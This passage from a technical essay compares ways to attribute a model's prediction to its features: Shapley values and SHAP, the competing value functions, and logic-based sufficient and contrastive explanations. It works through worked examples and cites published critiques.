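Advice that changes the model's output may not change the real outcome, as with the patient in intensive care. The bank may also retrain its model before Alice applies again. But if the bank had recorded her income as $30,000 when it was $40,000, it would only need to correct the entry, and the counterfactual would give her what she needs to contest the refusal.

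## Relevance as a share of the prediction

If the alarm's detectors switch on one at a time, the first one gets all the credit. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's earnings among its players that deals with this problem. A player's Shapley value is the amount by which the earnings rise when that player joins the team, averaged over all the orders in which the players could join one by one.

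To explain a prediction, people treat the features as players and the model's output as the earnings. They also need a value function v, which gives a number v(S) to every set S of features, usually the output one would expect if one knew only the features in S. With N for the set of all d features, the share of feature j is

φj = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! · [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain j. The difference in square brackets is what j adds when it joins the features in S, and the factor in front is the fraction of the d! orders in which exactly those features come before j. Two features can join in only two orders, so the formula becomes

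φ1 = ½[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1, 2}) − v({2})],

where ∅ is the empty set.

The best-known tool based on this idea is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) attributes its popularity to the game theory behind it, a fast approximate algorithm that works for any model, and well-maintained open-source software. The approximation matters because an exact calculation needs v for all 2^d sets of features, which is 1,024 for ten features and over a billion for thirty.

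### What the axioms settle

Shapley's formula is the only one that meets four requirements:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to v(N) − v(∅). If v(N) is the prediction and v(∅) is a reference output, this is completeness.
- Symmetry: two players who always add the same amount as each other get equal shares.
- Null player: a player who never adds anything gets zero.
- Linearity: if one game's earnings are a weighted sum of the earnings in two other games, each player's share is the same weighted sum of that player's shares in those games.

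The proof starts with a simple game for each set T of players, worth 1 if everyone in T has joined and 0 otherwise. Players outside T add nothing, so they get zero, and the players in T are interchangeable, so they get 1/|T| each. Every game that is worth 0 for an empty team is a weighted sum of these simple games, so linearity determines its shares. If the alarm's game is worth 1 once either detector has joined, it equals the game for "smoke has joined" plus the game for "heat has joined" minus the game for "both have joined", and smoke gets 1 + 0 − ½ = ½.

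Linearity is the hardest of the four axioms to justify. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that the sum of two games has no obvious meaning, and they cite a game theory textbook's description of the axiom as "not nearly so innocent as the other two". Without linearity, however, the other axioms would allow every feature that isn't a null player to get the same share, which wouldn't show which features matter more.

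They argue that the Shapley value is just as uninformative for some models that multiply features. If f is the product of d independent features that each have mean zero, every feature gets f(x)/d. With f = x1x2 at (1, 100), each feature gets 50. The even split is defensible because the expected output is zero until both features are known. But it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the second value was unusually large.

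A feature's share also doesn't indicate whether to raise or lower its value to get a higher output. Kumar and colleagues take f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², with x drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0 and f(1) = 2, so at x = 1 the feature has a share of +2. But 2 is the function's maximum, so raising x from 1 would lower the output even though the share is positive.

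The uniqueness theorem fixes the division only after someone has chosen v, and it gives no reason to choose one v over another. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) lists several methods that use Shapley's formula but give very different results, and concludes that the uniqueness result is therefore meaningless. That is a little harsh, since the theorem does rule out other ways of dividing the same game. But the axioms are about v, while people want to draw conclusions about f, and a feature that f ignores need not be a null player in v. *The Explanation Game* (2019) likewise concludes that satisfying the axioms does not make an explanation relevant to the user's question.

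### Ways of leaving a feature out

A model needs a value for every feature, so calculating v(S) requires a completion, a rule for filling in the features outside S. The simplest completion takes them from a fixed baseline x′, which gives v(S) = f(xS, x′rest). For the alarm at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), v(∅) is 0 and the other three values are 1, so each detector gets ½. Integrated Gradients also gave each detector ½, but the two methods can differ, as in the earlier example of min(x1, x2).

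Another completion, marginal averaging, draws the missing features from the data, ignoring the values of the features in S, so that v(S) = E[f(xS, Xrest)]. If the two detectors are independent fair coins, the alarm rings three quarters of the time, so v(∅) is ¾. The other values are still 1, and each detector gets ½ × ¼ = 1/8. If each detector instead goes off independently one day in a hundred, the alarm rarely rings, and each share rises to about 0.49. The wiring and the input are the same, but the prediction is now much further from the average.

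Conditioning averages only over cases that match x on the features in S, so v(S) = E[f(X) | XS = xS]. When the features are independent, this gives the same result as marginal averaging. If the detectors are exact copies and go off half the time, the alarm rings half the time, so v(∅) is ½ and each detector gets ¼.

When features are copies of each other, marginal averaging also depends on how one draws the missing features. Drawing them together keeps them equal, which gives v(∅) = 1/2 and a share of 1/4 each for the alarm. Drawing each one separately treats them as independent, which gives v(∅) = 3/4 and a share of 1/8 each. Sundararajan and Najmi make the same point with a product of two copied features. From here on, marginal averaging means drawing the missing features together.

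Marginal averaging and conditioning can give the same shares even when the features are dependent, so Sarpong and Commey's statement that the shares always differ in that case is slightly too strong. For the alarm with copied detectors, both methods give each detector ¼, because the two detectors play the same role and there is only ½ to divide. The shares differ when the model treats the copies differently.

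One can also define v(S) as the expected output after an intervention sets the features in S to their actual values. As with Alice's master's degree, the intervention could change the entries in the computer or change the world, and the two can give different values of v(S).

Finally, v(S) can measure how well the features in S predict the outcome Y. Kumar and colleagues trace this use to work on linear regression from 1987, in which v(S) was the proportion of the variation in Y explained by a model using only those features. The shares then describe how useful each feature is over the whole dataset. Suppose Y is a fair coin flip and two columns are both copies of it. Guessing is right half the time and either column alone is right every time, so the two columns split the gain of ½ and get ¼ each. Raskutti and colleagues also define a null condition based on prediction error, under which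 a feature is irrelevant if the best achievable error is no higher without it. Each column is individually irrelevant under that condition, since the other can replace it.

### A feature that the model ignores

Let f(x1, x2) = x2, where x2 is 0 or 1 with equal probability and x1 always equals x2. The input is (1, 1).

| Completion | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1, 2}) | Share of x1 | Share of x2 |
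|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Marginal averaging | ½ | ½ | 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Conditioning | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 | ¼ | ¼ |

Marginal averaging and conditioning differ only in v({1}). If we condition on x1 = 1, x2 must also be 1, so the expected output rises to 1 and x1 receives credit even though f doesn't depend on it. Marginal averaging pairs x1 = 1 with a fresh coin toss for x2, so the expected output stays at ½ and x1 receives no credit. But half of those tosses give (1, 0), an off-distribution input, which the data source would never produce. Rozenfeld gives the example of a person under 16 with a driving licence. The fixed baseline has the same problem because it also requires evaluating f at (1, 0).

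We know what f does at (1, 0) because we defined it, but a trained network may do anything there, since its training data didn't constrain it. For example, the models f(x1, x2) = x2 + c(x1 − x2), where c is any number, all make the same predictions in real cases, because the added term is always zero. Under marginal averaging, the shares at (1, 1) are c/2 for x1 and (1 − c)/2 for x2. With c = 10 they are 5 and −4.5, although the prediction is only ½ above average. A developer could produce any pair of shares that adds up to ½ by choosing c. Conditioning gives ¼ and ¼ for every c, because it never uses the model's output on an impossible input.

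### The case for marginal averaging

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use the same example with the columns swapped. Conditioning gives credit to the copy that the model ignores, which they take as a sign that conditioning is wrong. They distinguish changing an input to the model from changing what it describes in the world, and their argument concerns only the first. Overwriting one input leaves the others unchanged, so the expected output after setting the inputs in S is E[f(xS, Xrest)], which is what marginal averaging computes. The argument requires no knowledge of what causes what in the world.

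Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP using conditional averages, but their software used marginal averages as an approximation because conditional ones are hard to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation was the right definition, and that researchers who tried to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional averages better were making it worse. Readers therefore cannot tell from the label "SHAP" which value function produced the numbers. Kumar and colleagues classify SHAP's version for decision trees as conditional, while Lundberg told Sundararajan and Najmi by email that it assumes "the distribution generated by the tree". Janzing and colleagues note that Lundberg and his co-workers later changed this version to marginal averaging.

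Janzing and colleagues also compared the errors of the two completions on linear models, where they considered a feature's correct share to be its weight times its distance from the average. In one test, they repeatedly drew four features from a dataset of smartphone movement recordings and trained a linear model to predict one from the other three. Conditioning produced larger errors. But marginal averaging gives this same formula for a linear model, so someone who prefers conditioning would reject it as the standard. The experiments therefore show only how much the methods can differ.

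Sundararajan and Najmi also object to giving credit to features that f doesn't use. Even if a model doesn't use a feature that a fairness rule forbids, conditioning may give that feature a large share and lead an auditor to think the model broke the rule. They add that conditioning violates linearity, but this objection is weaker. In their example, they calculate the shares for f1 = y² with only y as a player and for f2 = x with only x as a player, but for f1 + f2 with both. The shares do add up if both features are players throughout.

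They prefer a fixed baseline. They prove that the Shapley formula with a baseline is the only method that satisfies linearity, symmetry, a null-player axiom stated for f itself, and two further requirements. The first is that changing a feature's units doesn't change the shares. The second is that if f never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature's value never lowers its share. Unlike Shapley's original theorem, this one covers the choice of v, but only for methods that compare the input with a single baseline, which the user still has to choose.

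### The case for conditioning

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, defend conditioning by arguing that two models that behave identically on real data should get identical explanations. They trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The two versions made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. Marginal averaging gave sex a share of zero in the penalised version, whereas conditioning explained both versions similarly. A model can discriminate by sex without using the sex column if other columns predict sex, and marginal averaging will not reveal this.

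The experiment is not conclusive. The two versions could also agree on 98.5% of cases because sex had little effect on the original, and conditioning can give sex a share of the prediction in a model that doesn't use it, even indirectly. Still, the principle is sound, and Kumar and colleagues cite researchers who deliberately exploited the weakness. They built models that discriminated illegally on realistic inputs but behaved differently on the artificial inputs SHAP generates, so that the explanations looked fair.

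Sundararajan and Najmi worry about calling a model unfair when it does not read a protected feature, and Frye and colleagues worry about calling a model fair when it uses the feature through proxies. Both worries are reasonable, but they come from different ideas of fairness. Raskutti and colleagues express such ideas as null conditions. A rule against using the protected feature concerns what f reads. Demographic parity, a common criterion, requires the prediction to be statistically independent of the feature, so a model can violate it without reading the feature.

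Another experiment by Frye and colleagues has a clearer right answer. They generated 10,000 data points, each with a hidden value of 0 or 1 and 20 features that were noisy readings of it. In 1% of the points, the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. A standard outlier detector found all of these points, which were outliers because their first five features did not fit the other fifteen. The researchers counted an explanation as wrong if those five features did not get the five largest shares. Marginal averaging was wrong for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest, while conditioning was wrong far less often.

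The failures occurred because marginal averaging mixes features from different data points. If it takes some features from a point near 1 and the rest from a point near 0, the result is an outlier, and the detector responds to it as one. This is good evidence that off-distribution inputs can spoil an explanation even when the model works perfectly on real data. However, Frye and colleagues calculated the conditional averages from the distribution they used to generate the data, and nobody knows the corresponding distribution for real loan applicants.

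They also showed that if a model is so good that f(x) is the true probability of an outcome given all the features, the conditional v(S) is the true probability given only the features in S. The shares then depend only on how well the features predict Y. Frye and colleagues tested this on survey data by predicting whether people had taken LSD from their use of ten other drugs. They trained a separate model for each of the 1,024 sets of features and used its accuracy as v(S). The resulting shares agreed with those from conditioning in a single model. This helps someone studying drug use, but an auditor may want to know how a model differs from the data, and conditioning partly hides that difference.

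### The costs of either choice

Kumar and colleagues support neither side and call the choice a catch-22. Marginal averaging relies on the model's outputs for inputs it was never trained on. Conditioning requires a second model of how the features depend on one another, and errors in that model also affect the shares. There may also be too little data for conditioning. If measurements are so fine that no two patients share a value, conditioning on any one of them leaves only a single patient. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that every feature then gets the same share, whatever the model does. They fitted a linear model to data on 442 diabetes patients, and the model used only three of the ten features. Conditioning gave non-zero shares to the other seven, and after the researchers added a tiny amount of noise to the data, all ten shares were identical. Treating nearby values as equal helped,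 but the shares then depended on how close two values had to be to count as equal.

Conditioning also makes the shares depend on which columns the user includes. Suppose the smoke and heat detectors are independent fair coins and the data include the heat reading twice. With only the original two columns, conditioning gives smoke and heat 1/8 each at (1, 1). With the duplicate, each of the three columns gets 1/12, so smoke's share falls by a third although neither the smoke detector nor the alarm has changed. Kumar and colleagues derive the general formula and note that two fairness audits of effectively the same model could therefore produce different numbers. Marginal averaging avoids the problem as long as the model does not use the extra column.

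If the model reads both copies, marginal averaging can split the credit too. For f = (x1 + x2)/2, with both copies equal to 1, it gives them ¼ each, but a single merged column would get ½. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) requires that adding a redundant feature, such as height in centimetres alongside height in inches, should not shift importance between features, and reports that SHAP fails this requirement. A user who wants to know how much height mattered would probably agree with the requirement, but an engineer checking which columns the model reads might want the separate numbers.

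### Attempts to settle the dispute

The most common proposal is to choose between the two completions according to the purpose of the explanation. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), which Lundberg and Lee co-wrote, argues from two real datasets that neither is right in general. Marginal averaging is "true to the model" because it credits only the features that the model uses, and conditioning is "true to the data" because it respects the relations between features. This distinction explains why both sides can give convincing examples, but it does not remove the drawbacks of either choice. Marginal averaging still relies on the model's outputs for impossible inputs, and in the family of models with the arbitrary number c, those outputs completely determine the shares.

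Rozenfeld argues that conditioning is unsound and that marginal averaging should always be preferred. In his main example, f = β1x1 + β2x2, and the two features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. If β1 = 0, f doesn't depend on x1, but conditioning still gives x1 a share of ρβ2x1/2. He shows that in a two-feature model, the conditional shares are the average of the shares under two causal accounts, one where x1 causes x2 and one where x2 causes x1. For the copied coins with f = x2, x1 gets the whole ½ under the first account and x2 gets it under the second, so the average is ¼ each. Rozenfeld concludes that conditioning treats correlation as causation.

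This is a good argument against reading conditional shares as effects. It has less force against Frye and colleagues, who read them as describing the information each feature carries. On that reading x1 deserves some credit, since anyone who knows x1 can predict the output perfectly. Rozenfeld thinks an explanation must give causes, so he would not count this as an explanation of the output.

Other researchers use the causal relations explicitly, defining v(S) as the expected output after an intervention in the world that sets the features in S. If x1 causes x2, setting x1 to 1 makes x2 equal 1 as well, and each copy gets ¼, as with conditioning. If x2 causes x1, setting x1 does not change x2, so x1 gets 0 and x2 gets ½, as with marginal averaging. Another variant drops the symmetry axiom and counts only the orders in which causes join before their effects. If x1 is the cause, it then gets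 the full ½. Kumar and colleagues see this sensitivity to prior causal knowledge as a serious limitation. Rozenfeld replies that leaving the causal assumptions out only makes them implicit. This is a fair point, but a bank that doesn't know whether education raised an applicant's income or family wealth raised both cannot just choose whichever assumption is convenient.

*The Explanation Game* recommends starting from a contrast, such as why a rejected application scored 0.28 when accepted applications scored higher. Values for the missing features then come from accepted applications, which makes the question much clearer than using the average applicant for comparison. But combining one applicant's income with another's debts can still produce an unrealistic applicant.

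None of these proposals has ended the disagreement. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice of game as "a source of controversy". *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) keeps Shapley's formula but replaces SHAP's value function, which it rejects as misleading, with one based on which sets of features guarantee the prediction.

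## Relevance as a guarantee of the prediction

When both detectors are on, the fire alarm keeps ringing as long as the smoke detector stays on, whatever the heat detector does. The smoke reading alone therefore guarantees the output. Researchers in automated logical reasoning have defined relevance using such guarantees. Their definition requires only f and the range of values that each feature can take, not a baseline or a data distribution.

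### Sufficient sets

Let x be the input to explain. A set S of features is sufficient if

for every input z: if zj = xj for all j in S, then f(z) = f(x).

An abductive explanation is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if we drop any feature from it. For the alarm at (1, 1), {smoke} and {heat} are both abductive explanations. The set {smoke, heat} is also sufficient, but it is not an abductive explanation because it stays sufficient if we drop either feature.

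A contrastive explanation concerns what could have made the output different. It is a set C such that

there is an input z with zj = xj for all j outside C and f(z) ≠ f(x),

and such that no smaller set inside C has this property. The alarm's only contrastive explanation at (1, 1) is {smoke, heat}, since silencing it takes a change in both. Unlike the counterfactual explanations of Wachter and colleagues, a contrastive explanation doesn't depend on how far each value moves, only on which features change. Létoffé and colleagues point out that every contrastive explanation corresponds to an adversarial example, an altered input that gets a different output.

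One altered input is enough to prove that changing a set of features can change the prediction, but proving that a set is sufficient for the prediction requires showing that every input that agrees with x on that set has the same output.

A feature is relevant if it is in at least one abductive explanation, necessary if it is in all of them, and irrelevant if it is in none. At (1, 1), both of the alarm's detectors are relevant but neither is necessary, because either one alone guarantees the prediction.

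Suppose a bank lends to anyone with a high enough income and either savings or a guarantor, and an applicant has all three. The abductive explanations of her approval are {income, savings} and {income, guarantor}, so income is necessary, while the other two features are relevant but not necessary. The contrastive explanations are {income} and {savings, guarantor}.

Each of the two abductive explanations shares a feature with each of the two contrastive ones, and the same holds for any abductive and contrastive explanations of the same prediction. Suppose an abductive explanation A and a contrastive explanation C had no feature in common. Because C is contrastive, some input z differs from x only on features in C and has f(z) ≠ f(x). But z then agrees with x on all of A, and A is sufficient for the prediction, so f(z) = f(x), which is a contradiction.

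The converse also holds. If a set shares a feature with every contrastive explanation, the features outside it contain no complete contrastive explanation, so changing them cannot alter the prediction, and the set is sufficient. The abductive explanations are therefore exactly the sets that share a feature with every contrastive explanation and would stop doing so if any feature were removed. The same is true with "abductive" and "contrastive" swapped. Létoffé and colleagues trace the result to Raymond Reiter's work in the 1980s on diagnosing faulty systems.

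It follows that a feature is in some abductive explanation if and only if it is in some contrastive one, so both kinds give the same list of relevant features. It also follows that a feature is necessary exactly when changing it alone can change the prediction. A feature is irrelevant at every input exactly when f never depends on it. If f does depend on it, there are two inputs that differ only in that feature and have different outputs, and at each of them the feature is a contrastive explanation by itself. But a feature that f uses can still be irrelevant at a particular input, and the dispute with SHAP is about such features.

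Which features are relevant depends on what counts as a minimal explanation. If {1} and {2, 3} are both abductive explanations of a prediction, all three features are relevant. If we accepted only explanations with the fewest features, only {1} would remain, and features 2 and 3 would become irrelevant. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) proves that a feature that is irrelevant under the usual definition remains irrelevant under the stricter one.

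### Finding an explanation with a solver

To find an abductive explanation, one can translate the model into logical constraints and use a solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a set of constraints or proves that there are none. The search begins by holding all the features at their actual values, which is certainly sufficient. It then takes each feature j in turn:

1. Release j, and ask the solver for an input that agrees with x on the features still held but has a different output.
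2. If there is no such input, leave j free from then on.
3. If there is one, hold j again and go on to the next feature.

The features still held at the end are an abductive explanation. A single pass is enough because if releasing feature j breaks the guarantee while many other features are held, releasing j will also break the guarantee when fewer of them are held.

For the alarm, suppose we release smoke first. The solver finds no input with heat on and the alarm silent, so smoke stays free. When we then release heat, the solver finds (0, 0), so we hold heat again and the explanation is {heat}. If we had released heat first, the explanation would have been {smoke}. A user who saw only one of these explanations could easily think the other detector was irrelevant.

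Listing all the explanations would prevent this mistake, but there can be far too many. A model that outputs "yes" when at least 10 of its 20 switches are on has 184,756 abductive explanations when all 20 are on.

Whether it is practical to find even one depends on the model. For some families, algorithms can do this in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Létoffé and colleagues cite such algorithms for decision trees, naive Bayes and other linear classifiers, monotonic classifiers, and nearest-neighbour classifiers. For other families the task is computationally hard, and researchers have written logical encodings of models for solvers, including random forests and other tree ensembles.

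Alice's mortgage application shows why guarantees are easy to check in linear models. She had 90 of the 100 points she needed, 60 of them from her credit score. To test whether a set of features guarantees her refusal, we give every other feature its most favourable value and check whether the total stays below 100. If credit scores go up to 850, changing only hers could raise the total to 115, so the credit score is necessary for the refusal. In a neural network, we can't always choose these values one feature at a time, because the most favourable value of one feature can depend on the values of the others.

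Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, who developed much of this approach, write in *The Explanation Game – Rekindled* (2025, unrelated to the 2019 paper with a similar name) that exact logical checks are unlikely to scale to large datasets and the models trained on them. The solver also needs the model's structure or weights, so someone who can only submit inputs and observe outputs cannot use it. They can find a counterexample to a guarantee, but they cannot prove the guarantee unless they can try every input.

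### The case against SHAP

In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) use a model with two yes-or-no features to argue that SHAP can give the wrong answer even when calculated exactly. The output is 1 if x1 = 1. If x1 = 0, the output is 3/2 when x2 = 1 and −1/2 when x2 = 0. The input to explain is (1, 1), and all four possible inputs are equally likely.

| Features held, S | Outputs still possible | Average output, v(S) | Sufficient? |
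|---|---|---|---|
| none | −1/2, 3/2, 1, 1 | 3/4 | no |
| {1} | 1, 1 | 1 | yes |
| {2} | 3/2, 1 | 5/4 | no |
| {1, 2} | 1 | 1 | yes |

Feature 1 alone guarantees the output, so {1} is the only abductive explanation. It is also the only contrastive explanation, since changing feature 2 alone cannot alter the output. In the logical sense, therefore, feature 1 is necessary and feature 2 is irrelevant.

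The Shapley formula gives

φ1 = ½(1 − 3/4) + ½(1 − 5/4) = 1/8 − 1/8 = 0,

φ2 = ½(5/4 − 3/4) + ½(1 − 1) = 1/4.

SHAP thus gives no importance to feature 1, which determines the output, and all of it to feature 2, which makes no difference once x1 is 1. The earlier dispute between marginal averaging and conditioning doesn't matter here, because the features are independent and both methods give the same numbers. Using a fixed baseline doesn't reliably help either. With (0, 0) as the baseline, feature 1 gets ½ and feature 2 gets 1. With (0, 1), they get −½ and 0, which at least agrees with the logical definition about which feature matters.

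The critics can also make feature 2's score as large as they like. *The Explanation Game – Rekindled* replaces the two outputs for x1 = 0 with 1 + 2α and 1 − 6α, for any nonzero α. The averages in the table become 1 − α, 1, 1 + α and 1, so feature 1 still gets 0 and feature 2 gets α. The tree above has α = 1/4. With α = 10, the irrelevant feature gets a score of 10, although the output is still 1 whenever x1 = 1.

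### How far the problem extends

Huang and Marques-Silva began this line of criticism in February 2023 with *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, which lists three kinds of mismatch. An irrelevant feature can have a non-zero score, a relevant feature can have a score of zero, and an irrelevant feature can outrank a relevant one. In *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), they gave a decision tree in which the feature with the largest absolute score is irrelevant. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) then proved that, for any number of variables, there are Boolean functions for which Shapley values rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one. It left the question of how common such functions are to later work.

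One example is a decision tree that predicts how many extra-curricular activities a student will take up. It always predicts 1 for honours students. For other students, the prediction depends on their field of study and whether they come from an urban household. For an honours student in the sciences from an urban household, honours status alone guarantees the prediction, but it gets a score of 0, while her household gets about 0.08 and her field of study −0.5. A second tree changes only the predictions for arts students outside the honours programme, yet under that tree her honours status ranks first. The ranking of her features therefore depends on predictions for students who share neither her honours status nor her field.

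Classifiers like this invite the objection that SHAP is averaging class numbers that may have no numerical meaning. The critics therefore extended their examples to regression. They give a model with real-valued features, and then one that is Lipschitz-continuous, meaning that its output cannot change faster than some fixed multiple of the change in its input. The formulas are long, but a short polynomial makes the same point:

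f(x1, x2) = x1 + (1 − x1)(2x2 − ½),

with x1 and x2 independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. This function is as smooth as one could want. It agrees with the regression tree at the four corners, and its averages at (1, 1) are again 3/4, 1, 5/4 and 1. The scores are therefore still 0 and 1/4, even though f = 1 whenever x1 = 1.

Huang and Marques-Silva measured how often mismatches occur by checking all 65,534 non-constant Boolean functions of four variables. More than 99% had some input at which an irrelevant feature got a non-zero score, and more than 55% had one at which an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one. Only 1.9% had an input at which an irrelevant feature ranked first. None had an input at which every relevant feature scored zero and every irrelevant one scored non-zero, as happens with the regression tree.

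These frequencies describe all possible functions, most of which do not resemble a trained model. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* reports that initial experiments on publicly available classifiers also produced misleading rankings. But exact scores are too hard to compute for most classifiers people use, so nobody knows how often serious mismatches occur in them.

### The reply open to SHAP's users

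People who use SHAP can reply that its scores for the regression tree correctly measure how far each feature moves the expected output, whereas the logical definition is about which features guarantee the output we got. Someone who knows neither feature's value expects an output of 3/4. Learning that x2 = 1 raises this to 5/4, because the output would then be 3/2, not −1/2, if x1 were 0. Once x1 is known, learning x2 changes nothing. Feature 2's score is the average of 1/2 and 0, which is 1/4. Feature 1's score is 0 because learning x1 raises the expected output by 1/4 if it is learned first and lowers it by 1/4 if it is learned second.

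The same reply covers many milder mismatches. Suppose the fire alarm is ringing with smoke on and heat off. Smoke alone guarantees the output, so heat is irrelevant. If each detector is on with probability 1/2, independently of the other, SHAP gives smoke 3/8 and heat −1/8. The negative score for heat is sensible, because the heat detector being off made the alarm less likely to ring. Yet cases like this count towards the 99%, so we can infer little from that figure about how often SHAP would mislead anyone.

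Létoffé and colleagues call SHAP scores misleading unless they are zero for every irrelevant feature and nonzero for every relevant one. A measure of expected output, such as SHAP, was bound to fail that standard. A SHAP user who doesn't accept the standard can reasonably say that the two definitions differ and that this difference doesn't refute either one.

This defence justifies the formula better than it justifies the way people use it. People usually take a score of zero to mean no contribution, and Létoffé and colleagues cite a 2010 paper by Štrumbelj and Kononenko, whose work SHAP builds on, for this reading. Anyone who read the regression tree's scores that way would wrongly look to x2 for the reason behind the prediction. To protect the prediction against tampering, for instance, one would need to guard x1 and could ignore x2, but someone relying on the SHAP scores would do the opposite.

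Some published defences rely on SHAP's record. Létoffé and colleagues quote a 2025 paper by He and Shaposhnik, which acknowledges that studies have found limitations but points to SHAP's "demonstrated effectiveness", its part in scientific discoveries, and more than 34,000 citations of the original paper. The critics correctly answer that popularity cannot establish rigour, but a discovery that others later confirmed would be some evidence that the scores had been useful. *We need to explain our explanations* takes a more promising approach. It argues that each choice in setting up a Shapley explanation implies assumptions about the data or the explanation's purpose, and it proposes a card on which developers would disclose them. On a card for the regression tree, developers could state that the scores measure changes in the average output and that a zero may hide changes that cancel, which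 would prevent the misreading, but only among people who read the card.

Létoffé and colleagues want more than disclosure. They argue that the most significant conclusions in the many publications that build on SHAP should be reassessed. Marques-Silva was still arguing against SHAP scores in July 2026, in an invited talk called *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*. Reassessment seems right where a conclusion depends on a feature's near-zero score or on its rank in a single prediction. It is harder to justify for studies that used SHAP to suggest hypotheses and then tested them in other ways.

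### Scores based on sufficiency

In place of SHAP's value function, the critics propose

v(S) = 1 if S is sufficient, and 0 otherwise.

A feature then gets credit only in orders where adding it makes an insufficient set sufficient. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed the same kind of game in 1954 to measure voters' power by how often each voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one. In the regression tree, feature 1 gets a score of 1 and feature 2 gets 0. For the alarm at (1, 1), whichever detector is added first makes the set sufficient, so each gets ½. For the applicant with income, savings and a guarantor, income makes the set sufficient in four of the six orders and gets 2/3, while savings and the guarantor get 1/6 each.

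Létoffé and colleagues prove that these scores are zero for exactly the irrelevant features. If j belongs to an abductive explanation A, it completes the guarantee in any order that places the rest of A first, then j, then all other features, so its score is above zero. If j belongs to no abductive explanation, then any sufficient set that includes j contains an abductive explanation without it, so adding j never completes the guarantee and its score is zero. They also show that the scores stay the same if v(S) instead indicates whether changing the features in S can alter the prediction.

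The researchers also considered a smaller modification, which keeps SHAP's averaging but replaces the model's output with a yes or no for whether it matches the output being explained. For the regression tree, the averages become ½, 1, ½ and 1, and the scores become ½ and 0, so here the mismatch came from the sizes of the other outputs. The researchers tested the modification on six small decision trees from their earlier work. Across 112 inputs, the SHAP tool ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one 43 times, while the modified version never did. However, they had built these trees to expose SHAP's faults, and the modification makes no difference when the output is already a yes or no, so heat still gets −1/8 when only the smoke detector is on.

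The sufficiency scores ignore how much the output changes. For f = 100x1 + x2 at (1, 1), where each feature is 0 or 1, changing either feature changes the output, so both are necessary and each gets ½. If the features are independent fair coin flips, SHAP gives 50 and ½, which most people would find far more informative. Létoffé and colleagues consider it an advantage that the scores don't depend on the numbers assigned to the outputs. This makes sense for classes such as "cat" and "dog", but insurance customers most want to know how much each feature changes their premium, which the scores don't show.

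One can partly restore the missing information by setting a tolerance δ, so that an output within δ of the original counts as unchanged. With δ = 1, x2 becomes irrelevant in this example and x1 gets the full score. But the scores can depend heavily on the choice of δ, as the regression tree shows. If δ is below ½, feature 1 gets 1 and feature 2 gets 0. Once δ reaches ½, the output of 3/2 at (0, 1) counts as unchanged, so the tree behaves like the fire alarm and each feature gets ½. At δ = 3/2 every output counts as unchanged, and neither feature is relevant. The 2024 paper sets δ = 0.5 and counts a difference of exactly 0.5 as no change, so feature 2 is relevant under its definition. For only feature 1 to be relevant, the example needs exact equality, which the later overview uses, or a tolerance below ½.

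Computing the scores is also hard. For certain restricted Boolean circuits, SHAP scores based on averages can be computed exactly in polynomial time, but Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing the sufficiency scores is NP-hard, so researchers don't expect a fast algorithm. *The Explanation Game – Rekindled* therefore introduces nuSHAP, a tool that estimates them. It draws random orders of the features and counts how often each feature completes the guarantee, using enough orders to keep the error below a chosen limit with a chosen probability. An irrelevant feature never completes the guarantee, so its estimate is exactly zero.

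To avoid slow logical proofs, nuSHAP checks sufficiency only on a sample of inputs. A set of features passes if every sampled row that agrees with x on those features has the same prediction as x. The paper describes the result as accurate to the data but not to the model. This loses much of the appeal of the logical definition. Suppose the sample has 1,000 rows and the features are independent fair coin flips. About one row will agree with x on any ten features, so a set of ten is likely to pass even if the model ignores all of them. The scores then depend partly on which features happen to distinguish x from the sampled rows.

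Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five features from nuSHAP and SHAP on ten tables of data and on images of handwritten digits, giving nuSHAP the same samples that SHAP had drawn. They measured overlap on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives more weight to the highest ranks. With the features ordered by their SHAP scores, the average overlap was 0.84 on a dataset of irises with four features, 0.05 on a table with 85 features, and 0.00 on the digits. They conclude that there is essentially no correlation between the tools, which seems fair for the digits but is too strong for the iris data. The comparison cannot show which ranking is better, because the tools estimate different quantities. nuSHAP was faster on the digits, the hardest task, averaging 49 seconds per digit against SHAP's 281.

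### Impossible inputs and rare exceptions

The definition of sufficiency covers every input, including inputs that could never occur. In the earlier example, the model is f(x1, x2) = x2 and x1 is always a copy of x2. At (1, 1), if we allow all four combinations, {2} is the only abductive explanation and x1 is irrelevant. If we allow only the two that occur, (0, 0) and (1, 1), then {1} is also sufficient and both features are relevant. The sufficiency scores of x1 and x2 change from 0 and 1 to ½ and ½. The disagreement between marginal averaging and conditioning therefore persists in another form when we move from averages to guarantees.

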